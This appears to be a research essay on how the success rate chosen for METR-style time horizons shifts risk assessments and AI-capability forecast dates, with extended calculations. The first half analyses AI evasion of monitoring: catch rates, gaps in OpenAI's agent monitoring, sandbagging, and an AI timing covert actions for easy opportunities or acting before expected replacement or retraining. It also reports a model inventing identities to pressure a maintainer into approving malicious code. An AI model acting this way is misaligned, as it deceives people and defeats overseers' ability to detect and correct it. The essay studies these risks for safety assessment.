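Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case for low risk partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to hide what they do. It then argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that monitoring, reviews and restrictions would probably prevent much of the harm. The report assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones and has another category for diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately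 underperforms across many tasks. The required success rate depends on the category, because an irreversible attempt may have only one chance, while a model can sandbag one task badly without revealing that it is sandbagging others.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave limited support to this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing from it.

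If limited capability is the main protection, it matters how close models are to acting reliably without being noticed. One indication is that monitors in artificial scenarios had a catch rate above 80 percent, according to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report*. An AI that escaped notice 20 percent of the time would get through five independent actions about once in 3,000 tries, but a single action one time in five. The catch rate may also be lower against an AI that looks for gaps in the monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working system.

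So far, noticed misbehaviour has not ended the use of AI agents. METR's pilot study covered 44 documented incidents of misalignment, according to URIBurner, and all four companies involved have continued to develop agents. Anthropic also disclosed, according to Bot Mutiny, that Claude Mythos 5 had invented identities during an AISI test to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. People may treat such incidents as faults to correct rather than as parts of a plan. An obvious attempt to seize power would presumably get a stronger response, but a noticed failure probably has well below a 100 percent chance of ending a smaller act of sabotage.

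### Where evaluators set the bar

METR has used the 50 percent horizon in its reports on individual models to judge whether a scenario is close. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from copies outside human control. It later called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement too, citing a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. It also saw no important changes in the model's design, training incentives or access to tools. On METR's shared slope, the model's 10 percent horizon would have been only about 37 hours, so a stricter or more lenient success rate would probably not have changed the conclusion for plans that take people months.

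The wording had changed by June 2026, when METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5 probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some that no public model it had tested had solved before. Mythos 5 still misread some detailed instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task, but METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tests.

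The word "reliably" makes this a much higher standard. To complete a three-week project (120 working hours) half the time, an AI needs a 50 percent horizon of 120 hours. With METR's shared slope, completing it 80 percent of the time requires a 50 percent horizon of about 620 hours (roughly 16 work weeks), and 90 percent requires about 1,640 hours (41 work weeks). The higher standard suits research that continues without people. It comes too late as a warning that AI is speeding up research, since METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic in the year that included the Mythos 5 test.

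Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. In May, METR (2026) objected that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, partly because AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

Anthropic's current policy, in force since July, bases its threshold on the pace of progress instead of a success rate. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the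 models of July 15 had crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk.

A threshold based on observed effects avoids having to choose a percentile. It works for AI research because the effects appear gradually and people can still respond. It would be a poor warning of a seizure of power because the first visible effect might be the catastrophe itself.

For cyberattacks, AISI estimates horizons at both 50 and 80 percent success. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate for the 80 percent horizon that allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task. A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from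 a general goal. This definition specifies a breadth of abilities but no success rate, so a model that finds an exploit on its hundredth attempt could qualify. That is reasonable when failed attempts are private and use few resources, but the definition does not distinguish such a model from one that could attack a monitored network without being caught.

### Whether an AI could manage with less

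One objection to requiring very high success rates for hidden plans is that a capable AI would choose when to act. It could wait for easy opportunities, so its average success rate would understate the danger. Suppose half of its opportunities are easy, with a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed, and the other half have a 50 percent chance. If it acts ten times at random, it has a 5 percent chance of staying hidden all ten times. If it always recognizes the easy opportunities, that chance rises to 90 percent. If it tells them apart with 90 percent accuracy, the chance is 54 percent.

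The average can mislead, as this objection says, but choosing the right moment to act is itself difficult. Princeton HAL's results suggest that newer models have not become better at telling which tasks they will fail. An AI would also have to tell real opportunities from tests designed to look like them. Developers cannot count on it failing to do so, because Anthropic's own risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

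Recovery from errors is a better reason to use a lower success rate in the other scenarios. The Astra models repaired their tools during the Zero Energy test. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can complete a whole attack and recover from failures along the way, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an AI can fix a broken program more easily than it can allay a person's suspicion, and covering up a mistake adds another action that someone might notice.

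An AI might also act on poor odds because it expects to lose the ability to act later. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of success now and would have a 50 percent chance in a year. If developers are likely to replace or retrain it, leaving only a 15 percent chance that it can still act by then, waiting gives it a 7.5 percent chance of success overall. An AI that cares only about success would act now. Waiting becomes better if the chance that it can still act exceeds 20 percent, or if it trusts a later model to pursue the same goals.

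The usual reply, that most such attempts would fail and serve as warnings, is reassuring only if the failures are harmless and people respond to them. An AI that overestimates its chances could also act well before it is likely to succeed.

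## How the chosen success rate moves forecast dates

A scenario that requires 80 percent reliability becomes feasible later than one that requires 50 percent, and the ratio between the two time horizons determines how much later. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, suggested that "today's 50% task is tomorrow's 80% task", which would mean that the gap between the horizons corresponds to a delay between the dates.

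### From a ratio to a delay

Suppose that the horizons at 50 percent and at q percent both double every D months. When the 50 percent horizon reaches a certain length, the q percent horizon is still shorter by a factor of t50/t_q. It has to double log₂(t50/t_q) times to reach the same length, so

delay = D · log₂(t50/t_q)

A fivefold ratio is 2.3 doublings. The same slope gives a 207-fold ratio at 99 percent, which is 7.7 doublings.

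The doubling time for time horizons has roughly halved since METR introduced the metric. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to early 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August. After METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* gave about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for models from 2025 alone. The current figure, from the November 2026 evaluation by Kinniment and colleagues, is 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold when they double every seven months.

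| Success rate | Horizon ratio | Delay after the 50% date, 3.6-month doubling | Delay, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 90% | 13 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 99% | 207 | 28 months | 54 months |

Because the formula contains a logarithm, large errors in the ratio produce fairly small errors in the date. If the 50 percent horizon is ten times the 80 percent horizon instead of five times, the 80 percent date moves back by one doubling, or 3.6 months. The normal and Weibull curves give 99 percent horizons that differ almost fivefold, but they imply delays of 23 and 31 months. A curve with a cap on success is an exception, because if agents fail one in 50 of even the easiest tasks, they never reach 99 percent reliability, however fast the 50 percent horizon grows.

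Errors in the doubling time matter more, since the delay is proportional to it. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, which would move the 99 percent delay by less than three months. However, the reanalysis could not rule out that stronger workers did METR's harder tasks. If they did, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and the true doubling time could be different.

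### When the horizons do not grow in parallel

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. If growth speeds up, the higher-reliability horizon reaches a given task length with less delay. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The delay at 80 percent falls only from 8.4 months to 7.8, but the delay at 99 percent falls from 28 months to 20. If the 50 percent horizon needs five more doublings to reach a task length, the delays for that length are under five months at 80 percent and about 12 months at 99 percent.

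A slowdown would lengthen the delay, mainly at 99 percent. *METR Time Horizons* argued that the fast growth came from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, and that the pace would probably return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. If growth slowed to that pace a year from now, the 80 percent horizon would already have caught up, but the delay at 99 percent would be about 43 months. The 3.6-month figure from November shows no slowdown so far.

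The delay also grows if the success curve flattens. Suppose the ratio t50/t80 doubles every year while the 50 percent horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The 80 percent horizon then doubles only every 5.1 months. The delay is 12 months for a task length that the 50 percent horizon reaches today and 17 months for one that the 50 percent horizon reaches in a year. The 99 percent horizon would practically stop growing, because on a logistic curve the ratio t50/t99 would double 3.3 times a year, as often as the 50 percent horizon.

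A small, steady change in the trend's slope could make a forecast of the 99 percent time horizon useless. METR expects similar trends at all success rates, but nobody has measured the trend at 99 percent.

### Checking the formula against METR's record

METR's data allow a check at 80 percent. The table shows the first model in METR's results to reach each task length at 50 percent and at 80 percent success, with its release date. It combines results from the original and enlarged task suites.

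| Task length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 months |
| 1 hour | o3, April 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 10 months |
| 3 hours | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 months |

With a fivefold ratio, the formula gives a delay of 8.4 months at the current doubling time and about ten months at the pace Greenblatt measured in 2025. Both fit the record, but the older seven-month doubling time gives 16 months, which is much too long.

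The lags could easily be off by two months or more, because companies release leading models only every few months and several of these models had horizons close to the thresholds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, and counting that as an hour would lengthen the one-hour lag to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, already had an 80 percent horizon of about an hour, and counting that instead would shorten the lag to eight months.

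The 15-minute comparison is the weakest because it falls in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small change in a model's measured success rate could move either crossing to an earlier or later model. The lags at one hour and three hours do not have this problem, and they are about as long as the lag at 15 minutes.

### Which success rate forecasters use

Forecasts that look alike can refer to different success rates. The original *AI 2027* forecast extrapolated the 80 percent horizon, according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a critique of METR's metric. A commenter in tdo's LessWrong thread read *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve as giving a horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and contrasted that with GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes.

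By the end of that year, the best 80 percent horizon was about an hour, so the curve was about four times too high. But METR's headline figure is the 50 percent horizon, which was 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so anyone who used that figure to check the forecast would have thought the forecast was on schedule. Claude Mythos Preview reached about three hours at 80 percent in April 2026, so the forecast was probably about five months early.

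Cotra made the opposite kind of error, forecasting too low a 50 percent horizon. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the best 50 percent horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon is about a work week, near the top of Cotra's January range. But its 80 percent horizon is probably only about eight hours, so 24 hours would have been too high as a forecast of the 80 percent horizon.

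The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, now also relies on several other measures. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", defined roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This definition includes reliability without specifying a percentile, since a company would not dismiss its researchers if the agents' failures cost it more than the researchers did.

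Their simple methods extrapolate quantities such as the speedup that staff report, the share of research tasks at each level of automation, and "research taste", or skill in choosing what to try. These methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their more detailed AI Futures Model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. The median was February 2027, or somewhat later when they also required the speedup in May 2026 to have been small.

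All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. This update made the forecast about a year earlier, a bigger change than switching from 50 to 80 percent reliability would make at the current doubling time. Several kinds of evidence contributed to the update, most of all METR's report on Anthropic.

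Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, a speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. By Naam's comparison, the scenario's 80 percent horizon is 111 times as long as the one inside OpenAI. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would put actual progress two years behind the scenario. Both could be roughly right, because unreliable agents can still speed up research. The speedup is more direct evidence of when a runaway in AI research would happen than a horizon at any success rate.

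In February 2026, a METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, according to METR's progress report. The simplified version forecasts when AI will have automated nearly all AI research. That milestone is defined by how much of the work AI does, so a forecaster comparing it with a time horizon would still have to decide how reliable the AI must be.

### Moss's dates at 50 and 80 percent

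In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss calculated dates for both success rates from the same data. For the main analysis, Moss fitted several growth trends to data from METR's enlarged suite, ending with GPT-5.2. The linear trend has a constant doubling time, which Moss estimated at 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1). The quadratic trend accelerates. The power-law trend can accelerate or slow down, but accelerates in these data.

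The table gives the average predicted date for each trend. A horizon of 125 years is one proposed threshold for the fully automated coder in the AI Futures Model.

| Horizon and trend | 50% | 80%, task of average difficulty | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, linear | September 2028 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| One month, quadratic | November 2027 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
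| One month, power law | January 2028 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 125 years, linear | July 2032 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| 125 years, quadratic | December 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| 125 years, power law | June 2030 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

On the linear trend, the delay between reaching 50 percent and 80 percent success on a random task is 25 months for both one-month and 125-year tasks, which matches the formula for parallel growth. On the quadratic trend, the delay is 14 months for one-month tasks and 12 months for 125-year tasks, because growth is faster by then.

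A delay of 25 months at 4.3 months per doubling implies a ratio of about 56, while METR's models share a ratio of about five. Moss's larger ratio probably reflects the errors in estimated task lengths that Barry pointed out. With a fivefold ratio, the linear delay would be ten months, and the date for one-month tasks at 80 percent would move from October 2030 to July 2029.

The choice of trend matters at least as much, moving the 50 percent date for 125-year tasks by 31 months. Moss found that all the trends fit the existing data about equally well. A fourth trend, in which ability levels off, almost never reaches either length. The intervals are also wide. For one-month tasks at 50 percent, the linear trend's 95 percent interval runs from March 2028 to May 2029, and Moss warns that it is too narrow because the model treats the human times as exact.

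### Matching human reliability instead

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing fixed success rates with a comparison to people, measuring the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than they are. METR's workers often failed at long tasks, and their success curve falls to 50 percent at 98 minutes. Requiring an agent to complete half of all month-long tasks to count as human-level is therefore a much harder test than METR's workers passed.

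The proposed horizon is the length at which the agent's curve crosses the human one. In the notation with base-2 logarithms, this is

log₂ t = (α_agent − α_human) / (β_agent − β_human)

GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's workers on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours. The workers did better on longer tasks because their curve is shallower, with a slope of 0.38 per doubling of task length. If an agent's slope falls to 0.38 and its α is higher than the human α, the curves never cross and the horizon becomes infinite.

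This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. An accelerating curve fitted to it predicted that AI would overtake METR's workers at every length by September 2026. The post also considered hypothetical workers who succeed on 50 or 80 percent of 16-hour tasks, instead of the measured 22 percent. These higher rates moved the date only to December 2026 and April 2027, respectively.

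The horizons themselves are far less stable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a human-reliability horizon of 440 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.40, had one of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. When the comparison is with workers who complete half of the 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 36 minutes, slightly less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. According to the post, the larger number should not be taken literally, and better human data is needed.

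METR considers its human success rates a weak standard because it did not give the workers enough incentive to finish long tasks. A commenter also objected that agents' slopes had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. The post's author replied that a regression did show them moving towards the human slope, but agreed that the trend was noisy. Extrapolating the slope alone would put the crossover around 2029.

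METR later found that a single slope for all models, about 0.58 per doubling, predicts best, which strengthens the commenter's objection. If the slope stays fixed, each doubling of the 50 percent horizon moves the crossing point by 0.58 / (0.58 − 0.38), or 2.9 doublings. A 6.8-month doubling time then becomes 2.3 months, close to the reported 1.9, although the agents are improving no faster. Most of the difference between 6.8 and 1.9 months therefore comes from the geometry of two shallow curves. With a fixed slope, the horizon also never becomes infinite.

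Comparing agents with people is useful for predicting when companies will replace workers. It is less useful for predicting when a catastrophe will happen, because an AI's plan is no more likely to work if people would fail at it too. The post acknowledges that fixed success rates are better for judging whether a model meets an absolute standard of reliability.

### One task at four success rates

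Suppose the hardest part of a cyberattack takes a skilled person four work weeks, or 160 hours. If GPT-6 Astra had a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours when it came out in September 2026, that horizon has to double twice to reach 160 hours. The next table uses the fivefold and 207-fold ratios to calculate what the other success rates require. At 10 percent success, the task length on the logistic curve is 13 times the 50 percent horizon.

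| Success rate required | 50% horizon the agent needs | Date, 3.6-month doubling | Date, each doubling 10% quicker | Date, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 hours | early 2026 | early 2026 | early 2026 |
| 50% | 160 hours | April 2027 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 80% | 800 hours | January 2028 | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 99% | 33,000 hours | August 2029 | August 2028 | May 2032 |

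If an attacker needs to break into only one of ten similar companies, and the attempts are independent, a 10 percent chance against each gives a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Claude Opus 4.6 had the necessary 12-hour horizon in February 2026, so a forecaster who waits for the 50 percent date in April 2027 is more than a year late. With a constant hazard, the 10 percent horizon is only 3.3 times the 50 percent one, and the attack becomes feasible around October 2026, still six months before the 50 percent date.

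If the attacker needs one particular company and a failed attempt would alert its defenders, 80 percent may be the better standard, which would make the 50 percent date about eight months too early. If the attack is one of 69 equally hard steps in a hidden plan that any failure would expose, each step needs a success rate of about 99 percent for the whole plan to have a 50 percent chance of success. The 50 percent date is then more than two years too early at the current pace, or 16 months too early if growth keeps accelerating. The same task can therefore become feasible in early 2026 or in August 2029, depending on the consequences of failure.

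These dates also depend on an attack resembling METR's tasks. If it is more like research inside OpenAI, where the 50 percent horizon in October was about two and a half hours, the horizon has to double six times to reach 160 hours. The 50 percent date then moves from April 2027 to July 2028, a larger shift than raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent causes. Some of that difference may only reflect OpenAI's shorter estimates of human time, in which case the 160-hour requirement should be shorter too.

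Most of the task lengths in the table are also far beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's early 2026 suite. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising with human time at the same rate on longer tasks. If difficulty levels off again between 40 and 800 hours, the 80 percent date could come soon after the 50 percent date. If difficulty rises more steeply there, both dates could be much later.
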